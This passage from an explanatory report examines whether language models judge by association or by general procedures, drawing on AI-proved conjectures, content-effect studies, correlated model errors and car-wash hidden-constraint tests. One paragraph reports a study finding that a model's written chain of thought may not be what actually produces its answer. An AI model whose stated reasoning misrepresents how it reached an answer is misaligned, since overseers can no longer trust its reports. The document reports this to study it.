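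*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues that training produces new abilities by improving small steps until long combinations of them become possible. If a problem has ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it solves the whole problem in about 0.1% of attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model solves the problem in about 60% of attempts. This could be called a new skill or a sharpened old one, so the dispute is partly about terminology. Both positions are compatible with models using general procedures for decisions like the bank's. They differ more on how far training can take a model beyond methods it already tries.

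*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) cut chains of thought short at various points and measured how much the model's answer changed. It concluded that rewarding outcomes alone does not ensure that the written reasoning drives the answer. The reward strengthens whatever computation produced the right answer, which may differ from the steps the model wrote down.

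### New mathematics

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing gives about 2n pairs, since most points have four neighbours at that distance. Erdős did better by using a longer distance within the grid. Two grid points are √65 apart if one is 1 across and 8 up from the other, or 4 across and 7 up. Counting swaps and reflections, there are 16 such moves. If the grid shrinks until √65 becomes 1, most points have 16 neighbours at unit distance. Larger grids allow distances with even more such moves, but the number of pairs still grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better.

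An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) reports that the model's arrangements have at least n^(1+δ) unit distances for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a fixed positive number. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

Nine mathematicians explain the proof in Alon, Bloom and colleagues' *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. The points of Erdős's grid are the numbers a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The natural way to extend his idea is to choose a richer number system of the same general kind and take more and more points from it. Sawin shows that this only gives Erdős's own bound again, so a mathematician who tried it would see no sign that the choice of system mattered. The model instead kept the size limit on the points fixed and moved through an infinite sequence of increasingly complicated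 systems. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had thought of this step when he once looked for a counterexample himself, but he found it "very scary" and knew that it often doesn't work out.

The unit distance problem was an atypical case in this report's sense. According to Noga Alon, the common belief was that Erdős was right, so the answer most closely associated with the question was wrong. Yet Arul Shankar, who studied the model's chain of thought, found that the model spent most of it trying to build a counterexample.

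The second result concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20 × 20 table, both are sums of about 2.4 billion billion products. A quick method computes the determinant with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a fixed power of the table's width. In the late 1970s the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that no such method exists for the permanent. His conjecture is the algebraic version of the P versus NP problem (Computational Complexity, *VP ≠ VNP*, 2026).

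Anthropic released an AI proof of Valiant's conjecture on 23 November 2026, and OpenAI released another later the same day. Anthropic's proof shows that, for some positive constant C, computing the permanent of a large n × n table takes at least 2^(C(log n)^(4/3)) operations. This bound eventually exceeds any fixed power n^k, because n^k equals 2^(k log n) with logarithms to base 2, and C(log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows k log n. Both proofs come in a version for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules, so it rejects a step that merely sounds plausible.

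These two results belong to a much larger group. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AIs and people with heavy AI assistance solved dozens of open problems within a few months. One was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved on 20 November with the company's internal models.

Retrieval of known text can't explain this, since no text contained the proofs. The models also didn't simply follow the approach that the literature recommended. Mathematicians had built a research programme, Geometric Complexity Theory, around a question that the Valiant proofs also settle, but Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that neither proof uses that theory. In October, OpenAI's AI proved the unique games conjecture, a problem that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz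 had spent years on. In Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), she says the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". Codes are the kind of mathematical object that such proofs depend on.

A more careful version of the objection is that the models recombine known ideas. This is largely right for the unit distance problem. Alon and colleagues trace most of the ingredients to earlier papers, and Timothy Gowers, a coauthor, guesses that a short series of hints would have led an expert to the proof. He was relieved that the model had found a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer finding one by trying many things until one worked. But AI has since proved conjectures too, including the unique games conjecture and Valiant's conjecture. The latter is that no quick method exists for computing the permanent, so a lucky example could not prove it.

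Association probably helps a model find relevant ideas, just as it helps a mathematician recall a useful theorem from another field. But the theorem still has to fit the new problem, and how often two ideas appear together in print doesn't settle whether it does. The results are therefore strong evidence against the claim that language models can only associate. They are weaker evidence about how often a model reasons well when nobody checks it.

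### From a proof to a decision

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 open problems. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) called the release more progress in theoretical computer science than in the previous three decades, if the proofs held up, but also pointed out that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given. The low success rate hardly matters in mathematics, because failed attempts can be discarded and waste only computing time. Most decisions can't be filtered this way. A hospital, for example, can't discard the patients for whom a model fails and report only the successes.

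Suppose a model writes 100 proofs, of which 10 are valid. With a perfect checker, readers see only the 10 valid proofs, but without one they see all 100, most of them wrong, from the same model. OpenAI's October manuscripts show a milder version of this difference, because only some of them had Lean versions. Grossman (2026) reports in *Mathslopapocalypse* that the company withdrew three and revised 14 within a day. Aaronson (2026) observes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that by 20 November several AI results without Lean versions had needed retraction, but none with Lean versions had. In Alon and colleagues' paper, Melanie Matchett Wood makes the related point that a successful proof doesn't show how many times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong.

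The training signal doesn't carry over automatically either. To reward correct diagnoses, a developer would need to know which ones were correct. A later test result settles this in some cases, but the patient's outcome can mislead, because patients sometimes recover despite a wrong diagnosis or die despite a right one. For a prison sentence, there may be no later event that shows whether four years was better than five. Developers can ask experts to rate such answers, but a rater may prefer an answer that only sounds right, which is the problem that checkable rewards were supposed to solve.

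The reasoning itself also differs. A valid proof stays valid whatever else one learns, because its conclusion follows from its premises, whereas learning of an allergy can change a sensible treatment decision. Practice at proofs should therefore help a model follow a stated rule to its conclusion, but it may help less with noticing when a new fact changes the usual answer. The difference is only partial, since searching for a counterexample means looking for an exception to a general claim, and the OpenAI model was evidently good at that.

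### Whether the skill transfers

People who hold the second view reply that reasoning skills transfer. OpenAI argues that the ability to keep a complicated argument coherent and connect distant areas of knowledge is also useful in biology, engineering and medicine. Its best evidence is that the unit distance proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model not trained specifically for mathematics. This shows that general training can produce mathematical skill, but not that mathematical skill improves judgement elsewhere. OpenAI's announcement reports no experiment on that question.

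Anthropic's circuits offer some support, because the last-digit features worked in citations as well as in sums. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* also describes a test in which the model was told about a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and other symptoms, and asked which further symptom to check. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, became active although the prompt never named it, and they led the model to suggest checking for disturbed vision. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested a different symptom. So an unstated diagnosis can guide the model's next step, just as Texas did in the Dallas example. But the patient was a typical case, in which the familiar pattern pointed to the right answer.

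McCoy and colleagues' tests of o1-preview give mixed evidence. Training for reasoning had made the model nearly as accurate on unusual versions of some tasks, such as forming acronyms from second letters, as on common ones. This is what one would expect if the training had taught a general habit of working things through. Yet the model still decoded likely messages far more accurately than unlikely ones, even though a program can check a decoded message instantly. If probability still affected accuracy there, one shouldn't assume that the effect disappears in medicine or law. However, o1-preview dates from 2024, and conclusions drawn from old failures have often been wrong. In 2022 the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow listed simple arithmetic among machine learning's weaknesses and thought that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs. In Computational Complexity's *Another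 Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits he didn't imagine that models would find the proofs themselves within five years.

A direct test would take two copies of one model, give only one extra training on mathematics with checkable rewards, and compare their decisions outside mathematics on pairs of cases that differ in a single deciding fact. If the copy with extra training changed its answer more often when it should, and no more often when it shouldn't, that would be good evidence of transfer. A higher score on typical cases would not be good evidence, because better associations could also produce it.

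Some decisions don't need transfer. A bank with a written income rule can generate thousands of applications, including ones from part-time surgeons and well-paid cleaners, and compute the correct answer to each. It can train a model on those answers and check every later decision in the same way. But a few lines of code could also apply the rule, so the language model would be useful mainly for reading the application and extracting the figures. Transfer matters most for decisions that code can't make or check, and it is hardest to measure there because code can't supply the correct answers.

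## The view that reliability matters and mechanism does not

Some people think it doesn't matter whether a model judges by association or by general procedures. If a bank doesn't let a model decide on loans, a loan officer will decide, and job titles can sway loan officers too. On this view, the bank should find out which makes fewer and less harmful errors on its own applicants, and it needn't know how either reaches an answer.

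### Meehl's formulas

The argument is older than language models. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared how well experts and simple formulas predicted outcomes such as whether a prisoner would stay out of trouble on parole. He found about 20 studies in which both had the same information, and the experts never did better. In a 1996 preface, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl cites a later review of 136 studies, of which at most 5% favoured the experts. In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979), Robyn Dawes presented evidence that even crude formulas, which give every factor the same weight, beat expert intuition at predicting numerical outcomes from numerical data.

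These formulas work purely by association. A formula that adds up a prisoner's past convictions contains nothing about why people reoffend, yet formulas of this kind did at least as well as experts who had theories about why they do. So a system's use of association is not, by itself, a reason to prefer a person.

An example shows why experts predict less accurately than formulas. Suppose 70% of prisoners with a certain record complete their parole. A formula that predicts success for all of them is right 70% of the time. Now suppose a parole board tries to tell them apart without further useful information, and predicts success for 70% of them. The board is right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

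In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) states that Meehl's result requires a small set of possible outcomes, machine-readable data, and a score that counts only average performance. An average can hide a bad error in an atypical case. Meehl himself gave the example of a formula that predicts a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema, which anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should overrule.

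Language models also differ from Meehl's formulas. Researchers usually fitted the formulas to the outcome they wanted to predict, and anyone could read the weights. A general-purpose language model usually hasn't been fitted to the decision it is used for. Meehl's work is a good reason to measure errors, but it doesn't show whether a bank's model or its loan officer will make fewer of them.

### Noise and bias

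People are also inconsistent. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, uses its title word for unwanted variation between judgements that ought to agree. At one insurance company, two underwriters pricing the same risk typically differed by 55%, when executives had expected about 10%. Noise adds to error in the same way as bias does:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

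Here bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation, or typical spread, of the answers. Suppose the right premium is 100. Underwriters who quote 80 and 120 equally often have no bias and a noise of 20, so their average squared error is 400. A model that always quotes 115 has a bias of 15 and no noise, so its average squared error is 225.

Nanyang Technological University's *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions* summarises research in which language models were far more consistent than people. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet act as sellers in 60 auctions. In each auction the seller set a reserve price (the lowest they would accept) between 0 and 100. The standard deviation of these prices was 23 for people and between 8 and 12 for the models. Average profits were almost the same,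 at about 33 for people and 33 to 35 for the models.

The models set consistent reserve prices, but these weren't close to the most profitable ones. Under standard auction theory, the most profitable reserve prices for the two kinds of bidder that Feng and colleagues simulated are 42 and 63. The models averaged 16 to 23, and people averaged 27. The models' bias cost them little because competition between bidders mostly sets the final price. In a decision where the same bias did serious harm, consistency would not make up for it. A bank can reduce noise by averaging several officers' opinions, but asking the same model again mostly returns the same bias.

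### Logic and belief

People's errors also follow patterns, some of which appear in language models. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, tested for content effects, in which the believability of a conclusion affects how people judge its logic. They wrote new problems that were unlikely to be in the models' training data, then changed the subject matter of each problem while keeping its logic the same.

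The easiest task asked for a simple inference, for example that if puddles are bigger than seas, then seas are smaller than puddles. Other versions replaced the false comparison with a true one, or with one between invented things such as "kleegs" and "feps".

The next task used syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. In one, the premises were that all students read and that some people who read also write essays, and the conclusion was that some students write essays. The argument is invalid because the essay writers might all be non-students, but its conclusion is easy to believe. Replacing the essay writers with professors leaves the argument equally invalid, but the conclusion becomes that some students are professors, and people are much less likely to accept it.

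The hardest was the Wason selection task, which dates from the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and people must choose which to turn over to check the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 3 could. Most people pick the 3. They do better when the rule is realistic, for example that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21.

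Lampinen and colleagues gave one problem of each kind to 625 people in the UK. They later gave card problems to 360 more and offered a bonus for the right answer. The main models they tested were Chinchilla, three versions of PaLM 2, and GPT-3.5, all from 2022 or 2023.

On the simple inferences, people and models were mostly right, and believability made no significant difference. On the syllogisms, people and all the models did better when the conclusion's believability matched the argument's validity. Their main error was accepting an invalid argument because its conclusion was believable. On the card problems, people and models did better with realistic rules, though for two of the five models the difference was only marginally significant. The individual inferences and syllogisms that people got wrong more often were also harder for the models, and the models were less confident on the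 ones that people took longer to answer.

On the card task, people did no better overall than picking two cards at random, which would be right one time in six. Only the slowest 15% beat that, and only on realistic rules. The larger models generally did better than people, and they made different mistakes. People tended to choose the two cards that the rule mentions, while models more often chose a card that the rule doesn't apply to, such as F.

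Lampinen and colleagues suggest two explanations for the shared pattern. Models may copy human mistakes from their training text, or they may learn to rely on believability as people do, because most of what they encounter is believable. Either way, the results support the claim that people judge partly by association. They also make human review look like a weaker safeguard. If a reviewer and a model find the same problems hard, the reviewer will be least reliable on the problems the model is most likely to get wrong.

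### Later models on the same tasks

Content effects have nearly disappeared from some tests and remain large in others. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on card problems. Half of the rules in these problems were about duties, such as a nurse's duty to wear gloves if there is blood, and half were arbitrary.

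| Model | Task | Accuracy when content helps | Accuracy when content misleads or is arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Syllogisms | 82% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Syllogisms | 85% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Syllogisms | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Syllogisms | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Cards | 68% | 40% |
| Qwen3-32B | Cards | 99% | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Cards | 100% | 70% |

GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, showed almost no content effect on the syllogism test but a large one on the card test, so a good result on one kind of logic problem is weak evidence about another. The syllogism figures are also imperfect, because Poddar and colleagues counted conclusions about nonsense words as unbelievable. All these models date from 2024 or 2025.

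Writing out their reasoning usually makes models less biased by whether a conclusion is believable. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, measured this content effect as the average loss of accuracy when believability conflicted with validity. A chain of thought cut it from 35 points to 10 in Qwen2.5-32B, and from 21 to 1 in Qwen3-14B. But *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that chains of thought often kept the bias and produced logical-sounding arguments for the believable answer. The 512-token limit on those chains may partly explain this result.

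### Models and physicians

Medicine has the largest body of direct comparisons between models and people. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025) combined 83 studies of diagnosis by generative AI, published between June 2018 and June 2024. The models' overall accuracy was 52.1%. Seventeen of the studies also tested physicians. Expert physicians were 15.8 percentage points more accurate than the models, and non-expert physicians were 0.6 points more accurate.

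The studies don't establish that models were as good as non-expert physicians. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between them runs from 14.5 points in the models' favour to 15.7 points in the physicians', so the studies couldn't rule out a large gap either way. Takita and colleagues also rated 76% of the studies as at high risk of bias, mainly because of small test sets and unknown training data.

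The studies also used old models. GPT-4 appeared in 54 of them and GPT-3.5 in 40, and both are several generations behind the models of late 2026. The 52.1% is therefore a poor guide to current accuracy. It still matters that the result depends on which physicians the model is compared with, so a clinic with no specialist should compare the model with the doctor it has.

### Reliability outside the test

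One objection to relying on measured error rates is that they hold only for cases like those tested. Discussing Takita and colleagues' review in *AI Performs Good Enough — Until You Need It to Be Right*, Grawitch (2026) argues that an average doesn't show how a model will do on a complicated case where missing one detail is serious.

Measured reliability can depend even on the form of the question. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* The best model answered 90.5% of multiple-choice questions correctly, but when the models had to write their answers, none scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but the models ranked in nearly the same order on both. A buyer who used only the multiple-choice test would therefore probably have picked a good model and badly overestimated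 it.

Tests also tend to supply the relevant facts. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) compared models with 50 people on an interactive task. With extended reasoning, the models matched or beat people at inference, but not at collecting evidence.

Supporters of measurement can reply that all this calls for better tests, and that professional exams have the same weakness. They should also insist that physicians be tested on the same deliberately misleading cases that researchers give to models (see the section on medical decisions). This is a good reply, but nobody can test every kind of case, and knowing the mechanism helps testers choose which ones to test. Bertolazzi and colleagues looked inside ten models and found that the internal signal for "this argument is valid" was similar to the one for "this statement is true". Adding the "true" signal could make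 a model call an invalid argument valid. The more alike the two signals were, the larger the model's content effect. Someone who knew this would test a model on invalid arguments with true conclusions before trusting its logic.

### Errors that models share

A second objection is that error rates leave out how errors are distributed. If 20 loan officers each wrongly refuse 3% of applicants, a refused applicant has some chance of being approved by another officer. If 20 branches use copies of one model, the same applicant will probably get the same wrong answer at every branch.

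Using different models helps less than one might expect. In February 2026, Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik gave five models from different companies, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 100 multiple-choice questions in both English and Turkish (*Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*). Only 23 of the 1,000 answers were wrong. Five questions received more than one wrong answer, and all the wrong answers to each were the same option.

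Two questions accounted for ten of the errors. One asked for the smallest human chromosome. All five wrong answers gave chromosome 22, the traditional textbook answer, though sequencing has shown that chromosome 21 is smaller. The other asked how likely a woman was to carry the gene for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, given a prior chance of 1/2 and three unaffected sons. Each son of a carrier has a 1/2 chance of escaping the disease, so by Bayes' rule:

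P(carrier) = (1/2 × 1/8) / (1/2 × 1/8 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/9

All five wrong answers gave the same incorrect probability.

Gündoğdu Öğütlü and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and it rests on less evidence than it seems to. The paper's figures show five cases in which a model missed the same question in both languages. For each of the three questions with only two wrong answers, both errors might therefore have come from one model. The chromosome and carrier questions are better evidence, because five errors on one question must come from at least three models.

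*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, supports the same conclusion. It compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On a second set of 12,032 questions, answered by 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Faulty answer keys may explain part of this, since models that agree on the right answer are counted as sharing an error when the key is wrong.

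A simple formula shows what shared errors do to a second opinion. If n forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have correlation ρ, averaging their forecasts multiplies the variance of the error by

(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. Averaging three forecasters removes about 15% of the error variance when the correlation is 0.77, and 53% when it is 0.2. The comparison with people is rough, because the human figures come from other research and an unexpected event makes all forecasters wrong at once.

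A developer who finds a shared error can at least correct it for every user at once, which nobody can do for thousands of loan officers. But someone has to find the error first, and that is less likely when models agree, because users may take the agreement as a sign that the answer is right.

### Reasons that people can contest

Some decisions call for reasons as well as accuracy. Suppose the bank refuses the full-time cleaner. If it tells her that her income is below three times the payment, she can use a payslip to show that this is wrong. But she has nothing to dispute if the bank tells her only that its system is right 97% of the time. An accuracy figure can justify the bank's choice of system without justifying its decision about her.

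Supporters of measurement can answer that people's stated reasons are often unreliable too. A loan officer swayed by a job title may sincerely cite income. That is true, but it is a reason to test explanations rather than drop them. The bank can require the model to name the rule and figures it used, then check whether correcting a figure changes the decision. If the model still refuses the cleaner a loan after she corrects her income figure, the stated reason wasn't what decided her case. So in these decisions, at least one fact about how the model reached its answer matters in its own right.

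### Where the three views part

Much of the disagreement is about three questions that evidence can address. One is whether a model's answer changes when the deciding fact changes. People who think models judge by association expect the answer to stay with the familiar pattern, while those who think training also produces general procedures expect it to change, at least in reasoning models. People concerned only with reliability can accept either result, provided that models are tested on such cases.

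A model's mechanism may also affect whether anyone notices its errors. If the model relies on a shortcut, its wrong answer in an atypical case may look just like its right answer in a typical one. A model with a procedure that it can also use to check its work might express doubt or correct itself. A hospital can tolerate a higher error rate if it catches the mistakes before they reach a patient.

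The case for ignoring mechanism offers no grounds for trust other than reliability in tests, so it depends most on whether that reliability carries over to use. A shortcut stays accurate only while the mix of cases stays the same, whereas a general procedure should keep working when the mix changes.

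## Whether answers follow the fact that should decide them

A direct way to test for a shortcut is to give a model atypical cases and see whether its answer follows the familiar pattern or the deciding fact. This is harder in medicine and law, where experts often disagree about the right answer, so researchers have used arithmetic problems and everyday errands, whose answers hardly anyone disputes.

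### Sums disguised as questions

In *Semantic Deception*, de Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) hid addition problems inside ordinary sentences. Each prompt began with a table that replaced the ten digits, the plus sign and the equals sign with other symbols, then gave a calculation in those symbols. In one table, "what" stood for 3, "is" for 4, "the" for 8, "capital" for 2, "of" for 5 and "France" for the plus sign. The calculation "what is the capital of France , answer in one word" meant 34825 + 6071, and the right answer was 40,896. A model that replied "Paris" had followed the usual meaning of the words instead of the table.

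The team wrote the same five sums with five kinds of symbol, from random letters to questions with a one-word answer. Each model attempted every version ten times, so each percentage below comes from 50 attempts.

| Symbols | GPT-4o | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random letters | 94% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Unrelated words | 90% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Sentence that needs no reply | 82% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
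| Request for a longer text | 60% | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| Question with a one-word answer | 40% | 88% | 40% | 94% |

Hardly any of the errors were of the "Paris" kind. Only ten of the 1,000 replies answered the hidden question, three from o1 and seven from R1. GPT-4o attempted the sum every time but often got it wrong. So the familiar meaning seldom replaced the task, but it did interfere with the calculation, much as likely text interfered with GPT-4's decoding of ciphers and believable conclusions interfere with logical reasoning.

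The percentages are less precise than they look because there are only five sums, so a model that always gets one wrong loses 20 points. The sentences also differ in more than how meaningful they are. One of them, "translate the previous text in french please , do nothing else", contains an instruction that conflicts with the instruction to add. Four of R1's five scores are identical to GPT-4o's, which the paper doesn't explain, so R1's results are weaker evidence than the others.

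De Leeuw and colleagues blame the errors on "the nature of LLMs", which in their view rely on statistical associations instead of abstract reasoning. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the results of o1, which is also a language model and got 247 of its 250 sums right. If relying on association is in the nature of language models, something about o1 overcame it almost completely on this task. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that familiar meanings can make a model get a simple calculation wrong when it gets the same calculation right with meaningless symbols.

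The paper also suggests that a chain of thought may make the problem worse, because only the two reasoning models ever answered the hidden question. The evidence for this is mainly the same ten replies, and o1, one of the two reasoning models, was the most accurate of the four models. All four date from 2024 or early 2025.

An earlier and better-known test, GSM-Symbolic, altered school mathematics problems. *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) describes how models in that test solved the original problems but failed after changes such as renamed variables. Those models are now several generations old, and their scores are weak evidence about systems that prove open conjectures.

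In a more recent experiment of their own, Aravindan and Kejriwal gave 13 models partly finished solutions to school problems, some containing a false step such as 9 × 4 = 15, and had the models complete them. Small models lost 50 to 60% of their accuracy when given false steps, while larger ones lost much less. Changing units halfway through, for instance from minutes to seconds, still reduced mid-sized models' accuracy by more than 5%.

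All these problems include everything needed to answer them, but in everyday advice the deciding fact is often so obvious to people that nobody mentions it.

### The car-wash question

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, but the right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Walking usually makes sense over such a short distance, so this case is atypical, and the fact that decides it is unstated.

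Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* put the question to each model through the gateway of Opper, a company that connects customers to many models. On a single try, 11 of the 53 models gave the correct answer, "drive". Over ten tries each, five models said it every time and 33 never did. Opper also had the question put to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose driving, about the same rate as GPT-5, which was right seven times out of ten.

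Some of the right answers came with reasons that had nothing to do with the car. Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving because walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In the ten repeats it made the same argument but recommended walking every time. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, was right in all ten tries, while the newer GPT-5.2 was wrong in all ten. The small model's answers may have depended on the fact that the car had to be there, or it may just tend to recommend driving, and this question alone can't show which.

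### How far a hidden constraint moves the answer

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, studied the question much more carefully. They began with seven models whose weights are public, which let them read off the exact probability of each answer. Their score is

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score favours walking. With natural logarithms, a score of 2 means odds of about 7 to 1.

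The team varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, first for the car wash and then for a coffee shop, where walking is right if the shop is near. If the need to bring the car decided the answer, the car-wash score would be negative at every distance. In six of the seven models, it was positive at short distances and fell as the distance grew, just as the coffee-shop score did. The need to bring the car lowered the score at every distance, but often not by enough to change the answer.

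| Model | Coffee score at 10 m | Car-wash score at 10 m | Distance at which "drive" wins for the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 10 m |

Qwen3-32B's odds in favour of walking were about 4,400 to 1 for a coffee shop 10 metres away and about 130 to 1 for a car wash at the same distance. The constraint cut the odds by a factor of 33, but walking was still the overwhelming favourite.

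GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving to the car wash at every distance. However, its preference for walking was weak even when the trip was for coffee, with odds of about 2.5 to 1 at 10 metres, so a modest shift towards driving was enough to change its answer. A similar question about replacing a flat tyre produced a smaller shift, and the model slightly preferred to walk to a tyre shop 10 metres away.

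Li and colleagues also stress that the two curves have the same shape, with correlations of 0.80 or more. This is less informative than it seems, because any two curves that fall steadily with distance will correlate strongly. The failure is that the score has the wrong sign at short range, not that the curve slopes. Somebody who had remembered the car could still be surer about driving 10 kilometres than about driving 10 metres.

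Adding up considerations can work well if the constraint gets enough weight. In another of the team's tests, a cheaper business couldn't provide the service the user needed. At every price tested, five of six models chose the business that could.

The team measured the probabilities of the two words without letting the model write anything first, so the curves can't show how a chain of thought would have affected its answers.

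A broader test, which did allow full written answers, put 500 everyday questions to 14 models. When a hidden constraint applied, the models got 84.2% right on average, but only 61.5% when the constraint was that something had to be present at the destination, as with the car wash. In 19 scenarios, the team also varied the strength of the misleading cue, for example by changing how near the car wash was. Accuracy was 70.0% with a strong cue, 76.1% with a medium one and 84.3% with a weak one. The right answer stayed the same, so robust judgement would have given the same accuracy at every cue strength. This is some of the better evidence that models from 2026 judge by association.

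### Paired tests and selectivity

Suppose the user is now going to the car wash to buy a gift card. A model that took the car into account should recommend walking, while one that simply favours driving will still recommend driving. A paired test uses two versions of a case like this, which differ in one fact that changes the right answer. Medical researchers have built diagnostic cases in the same way (see the section on medical decisions).

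Li and colleagues wrote 100 such pairs, called CORE-100. In one, changing "couch" to "lamp" makes the object light enough to carry. The two versions in a pair differ in length by at most two words. The team kept a pair only if at least four of the five people judging each version agreed on the better action, and if the pair also passed some checks on wording and confidence. Ten models then answered each version seven times in July 2026.

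Call the action that the constraint requires, such as driving, the constrained answer. Let p_A be how often a model gives it when the constraint applies, and p_R how often it gives it after the edit has removed the constraint. Selectivity is the difference:

S = p_A − p_R

The balanced score puts this on the scale of ordinary accuracy:

balanced score = (1 + S) / 2

A model that always gives the constrained answer has p_A = 1 and p_R = 1, so its selectivity is 0 and its balanced score is 0.5, no better than tossing a coin. But the same model scores 100% on a test that contains only cases where the constraint applies. A bank that tested a system only on surgeons who work one day a week would therefore give a perfect score to a program that refuses everybody.

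| | p_A | p_R | Selectivity | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 |

GPT-5.4's one-sided accuracy is 92%, but it also gave the constrained answer in 31% of cases where the constraint was absent, so its selectivity is 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61 and its balanced score is about 0.81. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint and would come first on a one-sided test, but it applied absent constraints 18% of the time, which puts it fourth on the balanced score. All ten models applied absent constraints more often than they missed real ones, so one-sided accuracy overstated how well each of them did.

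Nine of the ten models were less selective than the human raters, but the 95% intervals for four models, including Claude Opus 4.6, contain the raters' 0.867, so the data can't rank those four against people. The human figure is also inflated, because the team used the same ratings to choose the pairs and dropped those on which people disagreed. The trained raters gave the constrained answer 96% of the time when it was right, but of Opper's 10,000 members of the public, who chose quickly between two buttons, only 71.5% answered the original car-wash question correctly.

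Most of the missed constraints came from cases like the car wash, where something has to be present. Averaged over the ten models, p_A was 0.73 for these cases and between 0.92 and 1.00 for the other kinds. GPT-5.4 scored only 0.47 on the presence cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 got them all right. The models gave unnecessary constrained answers about equally often in every kind of case.

Selectivity weights the two errors equally, but often one is worse. Someone who walks to have the car washed has to go home and fetch it, which is worse than wasting a little fuel by driving to buy a gift card. Suppose a missed constraint has a weight of 10 and an unnecessary one has a weight of 1. Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro then both have a weighted error of about 0.2 per pair, and GPT-5.4 has one of about 1.15. A hospital would need different weights, since needless caution can harm a patient who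 goes without a useful drug. Reporting p_A and p_R separately is therefore better than reporting S alone.

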